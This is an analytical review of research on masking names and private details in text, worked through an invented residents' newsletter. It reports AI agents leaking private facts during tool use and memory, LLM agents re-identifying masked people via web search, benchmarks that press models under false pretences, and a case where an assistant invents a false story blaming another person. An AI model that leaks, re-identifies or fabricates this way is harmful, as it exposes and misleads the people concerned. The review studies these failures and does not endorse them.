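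Deciding what to mask is hard partly because questions don't always show which details matter. Ponomarenko and colleagues found that their models did noticeably better when a question contained a cue such as "near me", and that without such cues even people may struggle to judge what is relevant. In immigration or medicine, an expert may know that a detail that seems irrelevant decides the answer.

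For the newsletter, the query is the secretary's request for an item about the bus lane. The item needs the minister, the councillor, the firm and the helpline. It doesn't need Levin, Nair's mobile number or, strictly, Nair's name, because residents can ring the helpline about the hearings. The rule therefore over-masks only one entity.

The rule fails if the secretary asks instead for an item urging the council to put the hearings online. The strongest argument in the thread is that Levin, a resident, has missed several hearings because of chemotherapy. That makes Levin's illness highly relevant, so the rule would keep it and every household would read about it in the newsletter. A detail can be relevant to a text's purpose without being appropriate to share with its readers.

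This objection is much weaker in the setting Ponomarenko and colleagues had in mind. The supervisor is the data subject, chose to mention the back pain and wants an answer that takes it into account. Even so, Ponomarenko and colleagues treat the relevant details they pass on as highly sensitive. Levin, by contrast, hasn't asked the assistant for anything, and the people who would learn about her illness are her neighbours.

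### Relations between entities

The author-based rule fails when a text describes several people, and Lee's ReCoPII starts from this problem. In 703 of the 1,857 documents in the collection, at least two people's names need masking. Lee therefore looks at how the document describes the connections between its entities.

The method represents a document as a graph. Each entity is a point, and each relation that the text supports is a line between two points. Each line has one label for the kind of relation, such as contact or employment, and another for whether the relation is private. Relations of the same kind can differ in privacy. In one financial document, a company has the same kind of link to an employee's payroll account and to its own settlement account, but only the link to the payroll account is private.

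To decide about an entity, let *n* be the number of relations that touch it and *p* the number of those that are private. The rule is:

- keep the entity if *n* > 0 and *p* = 0
- otherwise mask it

By default, the rule masks any entity with no relations. For example, it hides a phone number that someone pastes into the thread without saying whose it is. This seems right, since the number might be anyone's.

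In the newsletter thread, suppose that a careful reader finds five relations:

1. Marsh funded the bus lane on which Marlowe Transport hopes to run buses (not private).
2. Okafor objects to the route that Marsh funded (not private).
3. Nair gives out the council helpline (not private).
4. Nair has a personal mobile number (private).
5. Nair offers to help Levin, who is missing the hearings through illness (private).

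| Entity | Relations (*n*) | Private (*p*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | 2 | 0 | keep |
| Tom Okafor | 1 | 0 | keep |
| Marlowe Transport | 1 | 0 | keep |
| Council helpline | 1 | 0 | keep |
| Priya Nair | 3 | 2 | mask |
| Nair's mobile | 1 | 1 | mask |
| Ruth Levin | 1 | 1 | mask |

The rule tells the two phone numbers apart, which masking by type cannot do. But because a private relation always masks the entities at both ends, the rule hides Nair's name as well as her mobile number, although hiding the number would have been enough to stop strangers from ringing her.

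Suppose Okafor mentions in one message that he has been driving Levin to hospital. That adds a private relation between them, so Okafor's *p* rises from 0 to 1. The rule then masks the councillor's name throughout the thread, including where he objects to the route. As a result, a private favour to a neighbour keeps voters from learning who spoke against the bus lane. Marsh is unaffected, since none of her relations is private.

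Lee's financial document has the same problem. The company has private links, so the rule masks its name everywhere. The document then lists a settlement account for customers to pay into without naming the company that owns it.

One reason to mask both names is that neighbours who had seen Okafor's car outside Levin's house could identify Levin if the newsletter said Okafor had been driving "a resident" to hospital. But as with the minister's brother, the best solution for a newsletter is to leave out the hospital trips and keep Okafor's name next to his objection. ReCoPII's rule can't do that, because it allows only one decision per entity.

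Lee's trained systems sometimes broke this rule when an organisation had a private relation in one part of a document and an official role in a sentence that Lee had added. They left the names of these organisations visible in 4.6% of mentions in the added sentences and 0.9% of mentions elsewhere, although the correct label for every mention was "mask". Lee counts these as leaks but thinks the conflict between the two roles may explain them. A reader who wanted to know whose settlement account it was might prefer to see some of these names.

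The result also depends on who marks the relations as private. Lee's instructions to the reviewing model count a relation as private if it attributes an affiliation to a specific person. Taken literally, that would include Okafor's seat on the council, so the rule would mask his name even if he had never driven anyone to hospital. The worked example assumes a labeller who treats official acts as public.

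### How Lee built and checked the documents

Lee began with 2,355 synthetic Korean documents, including contracts, medical records and customer-service notes. They contained plenty to mask but very little to keep, so Lee added material in stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini read a document and planned a few new details that an organisation might publish, such as a department's inquiry number, with their relations to other entities.
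2. It wrote up to six sentences expressing those relations, with placeholders where the details would go.
3. Ordinary code replaced the placeholders with invented values and recorded the labels.
4. GPT-5-mini reviewed the finished document without seeing the intended privacy labels. If it judged a new relation to be private and quoted supporting text, Lee discarded the document.

Lee decided on the relations before any writing began because a model that produces text and labels together can label relations that the text doesn't support. After all the checks, 1,857 documents remained.

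Four project members checked entities from 300 of these documents and agreed with 88.42% of the "keep" labels. They agreed with only 26.27% in a second version of the same documents, which Lee had made with SPY's author-based rule.

The gap is large, but Lee reached the lower figure by counting "uncertain" answers as disagreement. These made up 42% of the annotators' judgments on those labels, and without them agreement rises to 45%. Lee also applied the author-based rule to documents about several people, which Savkin and colleagues did not design it for. Three language models that judged the same documents rated the relation-based version as more natural, but they accepted only 35% of its unmasked items as ones that should stay visible, compared with 29% in the author-based version, a difference that could be due to chance. The case for the relation-based labels therefore rests mainly on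 the judgment of four people who worked on the project.

Training on those labels made a moderate difference. On a shared test, the classifiers that qualified for Lee's main comparison masked 47 to 48% of the mentions they should have kept when trained on the author-based version, and 38 to 41% when trained on ReCoPII's. The names and numbers were already marked for these classifiers, which only had to decide what to do with them.

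### How well software follows the relation rule

Lee also trained complete systems that find the entities and then decide which to mask. "Joint" training adjusted both abilities together. For each system, Lee chose the setting with the least over-masking among those that leaked at most 1.5% on a separate set of documents. Systems built on four of the five detectors met this limit, while those built on the fifth failed to meet it in five of six runs.

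The next table compares these systems with a detector that masks everything it finds and with three general language models. The models received that detector's findings and labelled the relations, and Lee's rule then determined what to mask. Each model ran once with instructions alone and once with three solved examples. The left half of the table uses 100 documents in which annotators had checked a sample of the entities. The right half uses 402 new documents that language models wrote from scratch, with no sentences added afterwards. All figures are percentages.

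| System | Over-masking, checked | Leakage, checked | Over-masking, new | Leakage, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | 99.16 | 19.55 | 91.53 | 11.78 |
| Joint systems, four detectors | 2.52–5.04 | 1.14–4.18 | 11.33–34.21 | 2.03–4.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 60.92 | 23.88 | 41.93 | 15.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 30.25 | 36.27 | 16.76 | 25.89 |
| K-EXAONE, no examples | 97.06 | 19.55 | 85.29 | 12.19 |
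| K-EXAONE, three examples | 64.71 | 20.90 | 51.52 | 14.14 |
| Solar Pro 3, no examples | 86.13 | 20.90 | 53.83 | 16.43 |
| Solar Pro 3, three examples | 40.76 | 21.34 | 34.27 | 14.61 |

On the checked documents, joint training removed nearly all the over-masking and most of the leakage. But those documents had only 238 mentions that should be left unmasked, so the true over-masking rate could plausibly be as high as 7 to 10%, depending on the system.

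The new documents are a harder and probably fairer test. In Lee's main test set, 1,734 of the 1,750 mentions to keep are in sentences that GPT-4o-mini had added to an existing document, so a system could score well partly by noticing which sentences looked added. On the new documents, which lack that possible clue, over-masking rose to between 11 and 34%. The systems still kept most of what detection alone would have hidden, so they had learned something about roles. But Lee can't attribute the whole increase to the missing clue, because nobody checked the new documents' labels by hand and a much larger share of the details in these documents should be kept.

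The three language models look worse than they are, partly because the detector had already missed about a fifth of the checked mentions that needed masking, and the models could not recover them. K-EXAONE without examples added no leakage beyond those misses. The joint systems were also trained on 1,245 documents labelled under Lee's rule, while the language models were given at most three. None of the three is among the strongest models now available, so we can infer little from the table about how well a leading assistant would do.

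The solved examples led all three models to mask less, but the effect on leakage differed. Solar Pro 3's over-masking on the checked documents fell by more than half while its leakage barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's over-masking also halved, but its leakage rose by 12 percentage points, so it was masking less without becoming much better at choosing what to mask.

Lee built two versions of each joint system. The relation-based version predicts the relations and then applies the rule, while the direct version predicts only "mask" or "keep". The direct version over-masked somewhat less on the main test, and on the new documents it did better by 5 to 19 percentage points with three of the four detectors. When the relation-based version wrongly masked something on the main test, it was usually because it had predicted a private relation, and at least 85% of those relations were not in the annotations.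 However, the relation-based version can show which predicted relation led it to hide a name, which the direct version cannot do. If the secretary could see that the software had linked Okafor to Levin's illness, she could correct it.

### What ReCoPII can show about public figures

All these results come from synthetic Korean documents, and Lee has not tested the systems on real correspondence or in other languages. The evidence on names is also limited, because most of the details to keep are organisations' phone numbers, addresses, accounts and departments. Only 58 of the 2,725 name entities in the collection are labelled "keep". These are public people whom a document cites, like the security expert in the recommendation letter, and fictional people in hypothetical examples.

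Lee kept a public figure's name only if the document gave that person a role that justified keeping it. This is close to the idea that a public figure's privacy depends on the matter at hand. But 58 names are too few to show whether software can learn that distinction. The new documents contain only 30 mentions of names to keep, and the joint systems masked about half of them, compared with 8% of the landline numbers they should have kept. A program that masked every name in the main collection would handle 98% of them correctly, but it would also hide every councillor named in a newsletter.

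## What masking does to meaning and how far it hides a person

Names in a text distinguish people from one another, so a reader can follow who approved the money for the bus lane and who objected. They also tie an act to someone who can answer for it. When the reader is a language model, a name also prompts the model to draw on whatever it learned about that person in training. Masking can disrupt one of these functions and leave the others intact, so how much it harms a text depends heavily on what the text is for.

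### Questions that need the name

Suppose the secretary's assistant removes names before it passes requests to a stronger model run by an outside company. The secretary asks whether Helen Marsh supported bus lanes before she became a minister. The outside model receives a question about PERSON_1 and can't tell who that is, so it can't answer, and restoring the name afterwards doesn't help. Similarly, if a student asks whether an essay misreads Helen Nissenbaum on consent, a model that sees only AUTHOR_1 can check whether the essay is consistent, but not whether it is fair to Nissenbaum's books.

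When a secretary asks for a kind note to Ruth Levin, who missed Tuesday's hearing, the assistant can replace Levin's name with PERSON_1 without making the note worse. The outside model has no information about Levin that would improve the note, and the assistant can restore her name before the secretary reads it.

Names of places and organisations can matter in the same way. In one question from *CyberMaskQA*, a company must decide whether to delete the records of an inactive customer in Paris, and its policy allows this for inactive customers in the EU. If the benchmark's masking label for locations replaces "Paris", a model can no longer tell whether the policy applies. "A city in the EU" would hide Paris and still allow the right answer.

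### What survives each kind of mask

Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) introduced *Textwash*, a free masking program, and explained its design with a sentence about Joe Biden. With every identifying word crossed out, the sentence becomes "XXX XXX is the current XXX of the XXX XXX". Textwash instead produces "FIRSTNAME1 LASTNAME1 is the current OCCUPATION1 of the LOCATION1", so a reader can at least tell that a person holds a post somewhere. The numbers let the program use the same placeholder each time a name recurs.

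| Way of masking | Keeps people apart | Shows role | Model can use its knowledge of the person | Software can restore the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | no | no | no | rarely |
| Numbered placeholder | yes | only the type of entity | no | yes |
| Consistent pseudonym | yes | only if the text states it | no, and it may call up someone else | usually |
| Generalisation | sometimes | yes, if well chosen | only about people of that kind | with difficulty |

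The filter in *CAMP* restores names, which requires a separate stand-in for each person. CyberMaskQA uses unnumbered labels such as USER_ACCOUNT, which are adequate for scoring a mask. But in a log with two users, a reply about USER_ACCOUNT could refer to either. If the stand-in is a pseudonym such as "Anna Cole", the outside model may shorten it to "Ms Cole" or "Anna", and the software has to recognise every form.

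Generalisation is the hardest to reverse, because two neighbours may both have become "a resident". It can also keep the most meaning in text that people will read. "The transport minister" gives the newsletter's readers nearly everything they need from Marsh's name.

Some masking removes meaning for almost no benefit. Textwash also replaces pronouns with a tag, which makes its output tiring to read. In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to pick out the identifying words in descriptions of celebrities. It chose pronouns 59 times, whereas Textwash had masked 2,365 of them. The pronouns GPT-3.5 chose included "they" and "them", which can greatly reduce the number of people a description could fit.

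### How much answers suffer

Masking barely reduces accuracy on some tasks. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and its accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 92.0% when Textwash had masked all the reviews. This is unsurprising, because a reader can tell that a review is hostile without knowing which actor the reviewer hated.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tested 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, including job applications and pasted emails. A model judged whether each new answer was at least as good as the original.

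| Who answers | Answers judged good enough | Private details sent outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full request | 88.2% | all |
| GPT-4o-mini, redacted request | 77.2% | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B on the user's side, full request | 81.5% | none |
| Both models together | 85.5% | 7.5% |

In the last arrangement, the small local model writes a new request without the private details and sends it to GPT-4o-mini. It then combines the reply with the user's original request to write the final answer. One user wanted a job application to Wipro, an Indian technology firm, and the rewritten request mentioned only "a company". The local model can put the name back, but the letter can't benefit from any information about Wipro in GPT-4o-mini's training data. Another user wanted a text message paraphrased, and the rewritten request described the message without quoting it.

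Simple redaction did worse than using the local model alone, so removing the details hurt the answers more than the stronger model improved them. The combined system beat the local model by four points, or about ten requests, but disclosed some private details in doing so. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the judging model agreed with human raters only about two thirds of the time. Both models are now old, and a user with a good local model today might have even less reason to send a redacted request elsewhere.

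A stronger test is whether a model can pass on the details a task needs while someone presses it for protected ones. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a document, a task and a written privacy policy, and had another model question them, sometimes under false pretences. The benchmark has 7,852 invented cases in ten fields, including medicine, recruitment and housing. The privacy score is the share of protected details the model withholds. The utility score is the share of needed details it passes on, so a low score means the model masks too much.

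The leading models withheld over 99% of protected details. Averaging that score with the share of needed details passed on gives 94.6 for GLM-5.1 and 92.6 for GPT-5.4, so they must have passed on roughly 90% and 86% of what the task needed. Nearly all their errors were therefore omissions of needed details. Llama-3.3-70B omitted more, passing on only 75% of needed details while withholding 98% of protected ones. Apertus-70B passed on 82% of needed details but withheld only 57 to 58% of protected ones. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model withheld more, at 66%, so larger models do not reliably protect more details.

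These models had a policy to follow, but the residents' secretary hasn't written one. Zheng and colleagues also scored the conversations mainly by matching text, so a reply that mentioned the oncology ward without naming an illness might well have counted as private.

CyberMaskQA seems to show a conflict between answering well and masking well. Ministral-3-8B, which had the highest recall but made many needless masks, answered the fewest security questions correctly, at 40.8%. Llama-3.1-8B answered the most correctly, at 78.0%, but was the worst at masking. However, the benchmark tested only four models, and Ministral often gave an explanation before the letter of its answer, so the scoring software missed some correct answers. The benchmark also scored the two tasks separately, so it doesn't measure how much worse a model answers when names are masked.

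Its examples are more useful than the correlation. In one log, Llama masked the labels "VPNConnect" and "LoginSuccess", so an analyst reading the result would not have known what happened. It left the network addresses and timestamps, which were the private part, in view.

### Leaving a fact out, blurring it or replacing it

All these tests treat masking as a choice about what to reveal, but people who notice a gap may also ask about it. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 792 invented scenarios in which an assistant answers a message for a user who has something to hide. In one, an employee needs time off for a job interview. The assistant can give no reason, a vague reason, or a false one, such as a training session.

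Seven models wrote the replies, and another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. The hidden facts were then guessed from the conversation, with half marks for the right category. Usefulness combines whether the reply achieved the user's goal and whether it satisfied the recipient. The overall score is usefulness multiplied by one minus leakage. The table gives averages for the seven models.

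| Strategy | Leakage after questions | Usefulness | Overall score | Rise in exact guesses after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Blur it | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Replace it | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Vague replies scored lower overall than no protection at all. Xiao and colleagues think that vague replies sound evasive and invite questions, which the models then answer more truthfully. Their judging model did rate vague replies as the most evasive, but this is a correlation and the recipients were simulated.

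Xiao and colleagues conclude that replacement gives the best balance. However, omitting the fact leaked less than replacing it for all seven models, even after the questions. Replacement ranks first because recipients were happier with it, partly because they believed something false. If a false answer is worth less to its recipient than a true one, replacement's usefulness score should be lower, and a fairly small reduction would put omission first.

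The result also depends on the setting being a conversation, where a partner or a manager can ask what "a personal matter" means. Most readers of a residents' newsletter will not write in to ask which resident missed the hearings, so the main weakness of vague wording matters much less in a newsletter.

### Is a plausible false name a deception?

A false name deceives readers only if they take it as true. It deceives nobody if a filter restores the real names before anyone reads the text, or if a note tells readers that the writer has changed the names.

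Xiao and colleagues defend replacement as "disclosure management", in which the user controls facts about themselves and the recipient still gets everything they need. For example, a manager arranging cover for Thursday doesn't need to know that the employee has an interview. They compare replacement to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session, or telling a landlord that you are moving for work when you are fleeing domestic violence. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings, where the exact truth matters.

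The therapy example supports a different conclusion, because "a personal appointment" is true. The phrase is a generalisation, the strategy that did worst in their tests. The tenant's story, which is false, is their best case. Few people would blame someone in danger for telling it, and refusing to explain could prompt the questions the tenant fears. But the danger is what justifies the lie, and most of what people prefer to keep private involves no comparable danger.

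They also cite the GDPR, which recognises pseudonymisation. The regulation defines this as processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately. Pseudonymisation protects a record, but it does not permit anyone to tell a correspondent something untrue.

The defence covers only facts about the user, but the paper's worked example concerns someone else. A user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, whom their firm has disciplined for leaking confidential material. The assistant replies that the partner has "mixed up the names" and that the leaker was Michael Torres, who left a memo in a printer tray. This reply wrongly tells the partner that they misremembered, and it may blame a real person for the leak. It received full marks for usefulness and sounding natural.

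In the newsletter, calling Levin "Anna Cole" would protect her, but people could mistake a real Anna Cole nearby for her. A false name for Okafor would be worse, since voters would credit or blame the wrong councillor. An assistant can nearly always avoid both problems by using a true but vaguer description. A user who wants a cover story about their own life should at least choose it themselves. If an assistant invents one unasked, the user may also be caught out by a story they haven't read closely.

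### Recognising people from what is left

Masking often fails to hide the person. Mozes and Kleinberg's "Iron Lady" passage still points to Margaret Thatcher. In their other examples, a text that names "Bohemian Rhapsody" identifies the band Queen, and one about an actor who struggles to say "penguin" may identify Benedict Cumberbatch. They therefore recommend a "motivated intruder" test, an idea from the UK's data protection regulator, in which people use only public information to try to work out who a masked text is about.

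Kleinberg and colleagues ran such a test on Textwash. They had 401 people each describe a very famous person, a little-known person with a Wikipedia page and an invented person. Another 366 people then read the masked descriptions and tried to name the subjects. They identified 18.25% of the very famous, 2.01% of the little-known and 1.01% of the invented. Readers could name an invented person only if the software had missed the name. In a second study with 20 celebrities, the identification rate was 26.39%.

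Readers identified the celebrities from small details. One reader recognised Daniel Craig from a remark that a film would be his last in a series, although Textwash had hidden the title, the series and the character. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the tool makes descriptions of ordinary people practically anonymous, which was a reasonable conclusion for human readers in 2022.

The following year, Patsakis and Lykousas gave the 1,080 masked descriptions from the second study to GPT-3.5, which named the right celebrity in 72.6% of them using only what it had learned in training. They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the original descriptions to remove anything identifying. These versions read much better than Textwash's, but the model could still name the subject of 68.3% of them within two guesses.

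### Models that can search the web

Celebrities are a special case, but newer work covers people who are not famous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, handles and personal links from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. They also had the agent try to identify scientists from interviews about AI, which Anthropic had published with some details redacted.

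Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 fictional interviews so that they would know the right answer in each case. They based the interviews on the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed all personal names and other direct identifiers. They also searched for matches in all 1,250 published Anthropic interviews.

| Texts | Identified | Main caution |
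|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | they had linked their real identities, and the summaries kept their institutions |
| 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 people (27%) | the researchers could check the matches only by hand |
| 822 invented interviews | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | every subject had chosen to be findable online |
| 1,250 real interviews | 43 people (3.4%) | nobody knows the true identities |

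The first and last rows differ mostly because their samples contain different people. Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk for the general population. For most people in most texts, the risk today is probably much closer to the bottom row. But each attempt on a Hacker News profile cost only one to four dollars, so someone with a long list can accept a low success rate.

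The agent in the Hacker News test was right in 90% of the cases in which it gave a name. Wrong answers can also harm people. In Wen and Li's experiments, when the right person appeared in the search results and the model still chose wrongly, it usually named another specific person, who could then face suspicion over an interview they never gave.

Turning off web access does not remove the risk. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 subjects from memory alone.

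Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of the invented interviews, all with subjects that at least one model had already identified. After software masked the remaining named entities, such as organisations and places, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the subjects. Masking more names therefore protected only about one in seven. The models identified the rest from ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of years. The 85.3% figure doesn't apply to people in general, because the test included only subjects already known to be identifiable.

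Replacing true details with plausible false ones hid people better than ordinary masking did. Across twelve model set-ups, it cut the average rate of correct identification from 75.1% to 34.2%, while ordinary masking cut it to 62.0%. Some models treated the false details as transcription errors because they contradicted the others, and still named the right person. This defence also adds false information to the text, which would defeat the purpose of an interview that others want to study.

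An instruction not to identify anyone cut the average to 21.6%, the lowest of all. The instruction protects people only from users whose model follows it. In 58% of the replies that withheld a name, the model still gave the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details.

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) reports less discouraging results from tests in which models used related texts to fill in the masked parts of documents. The models recovered direct identifiers such as names less easily than common details such as places. The risk to the person stayed fairly small unless the attacker had strong background knowledge, such as the original document or a short list of candidates. This is compatible with the newer results, because an attacker can find that background on the web for people who have written a lot about themselves.

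### Protection counted person by person

A reader may learn a good deal about someone without ever finding their name, and that is also a harm. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model could still infer about each person in a masked text. Its benchmark, SPIA, covers 1,712 people in 675 court judgments and online posts, and counts 15 kinds of detail, including name, age, nationality, occupation and phone number.

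There are two ways to calculate protection. The collective rate is the share of the details in a document that the model can no longer infer. The individual rate is the average of that share calculated separately for each person. Suppose a masked thread originally revealed eight details about Okafor and two about Levin, and a model can still infer two of his and both of hers. The collective rate is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The individual rate is the average of 75% and 0%, or 37.5%. The collective rate looks tolerable even though Levin has no protection, and the individual rate also partly obscures this.

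On the court judgments, a program trained for legal texts fully masked 99.7% of direct identifiers, but the collective rate was only 33%. That is less alarming than it sounds, because SPIA gives every kind of detail equal weight, so working out that an applicant is a man counts as much as finding a passport number. Still, the result shows that a program can mask nearly all direct identifiers and leave many other personal details exposed.

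GPT-4.1, instructed to find and redact personal details, gave better protection, raising the collective rate on the judgments to 67%. But its masked text scored lower on a measure that combines readability, preserved meaning and overlap with the original, at 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the legal program.

Oh and colleagues also tried a method that repeatedly looks for and removes clues about one chosen person. In the judgments, that person was the applicant, and with five of the six models the method protected the applicant better than the average for everyone, by up to 11 percentage points. On short online posts the pattern reversed, apparently because hiding details of the writer's life also hid the writer's relatives. A long email thread is more like a judgment because it involves several people who each have their own story, so software that concentrates on protecting the secretary could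 easily leave Levin exposed.

### Who is hardest to hide

Masking gives the least protection to the people whose names are most useful. Readers of a newsletter will recognise Marsh from her office, her party or her last speech even if her name is masked. An outside model that doesn't have her name can't properly answer questions that depend on knowing who she is. She also has the weakest claim to anonymity in what she does as minister.

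In the Textwash study, people with little fame were nine times harder to identify than celebrities. Masking has worked best for those who need it most, but this pattern is weakening. A soil scientist with a list of publications, or someone who once answered questions on Reddit, may have no public role and still be easy to find for a model that can search. Such people have the most to lose from the change, because they are now nearly as easy to identify as celebrities and have a much stronger claim to stay unnamed.

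Levin has almost no presence online, so a model with web access would probably fail to identify her as "a resident who is having chemotherapy". Her neighbours might recognise her at once, because they have noticed who stopped coming to the hearings. The motivated intruder test deliberately excludes this kind of private knowledge, and a web-searching agent lacks it too, so a text could pass every test described here and still expose her to everyone on her street. In the newsletter, the assistant would do better to leave out the illness and write that some residents cannot attend in person.

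## Agents that send messages, use tools and keep memory

Leaving Levin's illness out of the newsletter item protects her only if the assistant doesn't reveal it elsewhere. An agent usually also sends queries to search engines and saves files whose titles other people can see, and it may keep notes for later tasks. Each of these is an information flow with its own recipient.

### One request, eight flows

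Suppose the secretary gives an agent access to the association's email and asks it to write an item about the bus lane and send it to the residents' mailing list. A careless agent might take the steps below. The verdicts on these steps assume that the committee has agreed to let an outside company's model process its email.

| Step | What it discloses | New recipient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
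| Opens the bus lane thread | Levin's illness, Nair's mobile number | the model's provider | acceptable |
| Opens a treasurer's email because it mentions a Helen Marsh | a neighbour's unpaid subscription | the model's provider | unnecessary |
| Downloads the council's list of members | nothing private | the council's website | acceptable |
| Searches the web for "Ruth Levin chemotherapy" | Levin's name and illness | a search company | inappropriate |
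| Saves the draft as "Levin chemo, hearings" in a shared folder | Levin's name and illness | the whole committee | inappropriate |
| Emails the finished item | Marsh, Okafor, the bus firm and the helpline | every household | acceptable |
| Leaves the original thread quoted under the item | everything in the thread | every household | inappropriate |
| Stores a note that Levin is ill | Levin's name and illness | readers of later texts | depends on its use |

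Nothing is wrong with the item here, so a filter that checked only its wording would approve the whole job, even though the job discloses Levin's illness to three sets of recipients who do not need to know about it.

The recipient also changes from step to step. If the secretary asks the agent to write to the hearings clerk as well, that message should name Levin and mention that she can't come on Tuesdays. The agent therefore has to decide at each step whether to mask her name.

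If an agent keeps memory, it can also disclose information after the task ends. The stored note could be useful if the agent uses it to remind the secretary to send Levin the minutes. But a month later, when the secretary wants volunteers for the summer fair, the agent might tell everyone on the rota not to ask Levin because she is having treatment.

Agents can reveal private information even when they do what the user asked. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on 39 chains of office and household tasks. Privacy failures occurred in 87 of 240 steps, and in 67 of those 87 the agent had done what the user asked. While scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee, the agent revealed a covert investigation to that employee. While sending out family reunion plans, it told a vendor and the family group about health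 needs, a separation and a marriage proposal. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AgentSCOPE, in which violations often occurred during intermediate tool use even when the final output looked safe.

### ConfAIde and PrivacyLens

ConfAIde, published by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues in 2023, is one of two benchmarks that started most of this testing. It has four tiers of increasingly difficult tasks. In the meeting task from the hardest tier, three people discuss ordinary business and a secret about a colleague. The colleague then joins, and the model must summarize the business without revealing the secret. According to Hussain and colleagues, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately about 39% of the time on ConfAIde.

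PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, extended privacy testing from models' answers to their actions as agents. It expands 493 short descriptions of inappropriate information flows, each specified by the five parameters of contextual integrity, into stories and then into records of an agent's work so far. The model under test takes the last step, such as sending an email. Leading models leaked private information in over 25% of cases, even when instructed to respect privacy. Shao and colleagues also found that a model's answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

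PrivacyLens gives the model all the relevant material in advance and scores one final action, so it can't detect a careless search query or a note that causes trouble a month later. More recent benchmarks let the agent look for information itself.

### Agents in the office

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated email, chat, calendars and meetings at invented companies. They wrote 25 task outlines by hand and generated another 100 with a language model. In the standard set-up, each task has four details the recipient needs and four sensitive details the recipient should not get. A "violation" means the agent disclosed at least one of the sensitive details, so violation rates are higher than leakage rates. The table gives percentages for five of the nine models.

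| Model | Tasks with a violation | Sensitive details leaked | Needed details passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 8.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1 | 14.6 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate partly because it passed on little information of any kind. Agents that conveyed more of what the task needed also tended to leak more, but the correlation was only about 0.4. GPT-5 and Grok-3 conveyed nearly the same amount of the needed information, yet Grok-3 committed violations almost twice as often, so an agent can be about as useful as Grok-3 without leaking as much.

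The agents leaked more when writing to managers than to junior staff, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. Fu and colleagues conclude that models take rough account of rank and of who is outside the company, but assess individual details poorly. Such a model might do badly with a residents' mailing list, because the neighbours look like insiders.

Those models are now at least a generation old. In October 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues released AgentCIScope, which tests newer ones on 936 tasks in 11 simulated work environments, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter's agent has to tell an engineering manager how the job applicants are doing. GPT-6 Astra included a background-check note about one applicant's criminal record, which the manager had no right to see.

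All 12 combinations of model and agent software completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's toolkit. Running Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code raised its share by 11 points, to 43.6%. Over five attempts at each task, even the best combination leaked at least once in 46% of tasks.

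Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing or the source's exact words. They then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked, so these rates don't show how often agents leak in normal use. The differences between agents are more informative than the absolute rates.

The agents leaked less of the information that people conventionally treat as sensitive. On average, they leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. An agent might therefore remove the word "chemotherapy" and still pass on a calendar entry showing that Levin is at the hospital every Tuesday.

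AgentCIScope's agents, unlike the models in POLAR-Bench, had no written privacy policy and had to work out for themselves what to withhold, as the secretary's agent would have to.

### Long tasks and group chats

Staab and colleagues built a larger test, PrivacyBench, from 986 chains of about six tasks each. New emails, notes and calendar entries arrive between tasks. Every sensitive fact comes with a list of people who may know it, but the agent can't see the list. Without added defences, six models got through 68.1 to 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 13.0 to 52.9% of whole chains.

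Most of this gap arises because an agent that acts many times has many chances to leak. If leaks were independent, a model that handled 89.5% of tasks without leaking would finish a chain of six without leaking about 51% of the time (0.895⁶). Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with that score, did so 52.9% of the time. Its leak rate was also fairly steady, between 9.6% and 12.4% at each of the first seven positions in a chain. For this model at least, the evidence doesn't show that long tasks make an agent much more likely to leak at each step.

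Group chats are also harder because every fact in a message has to be appropriate for everyone who will read it. With two private facts and 400 households on the mailing list, there are 800 combinations of fact and household, and a single inappropriate one is enough for a leak.

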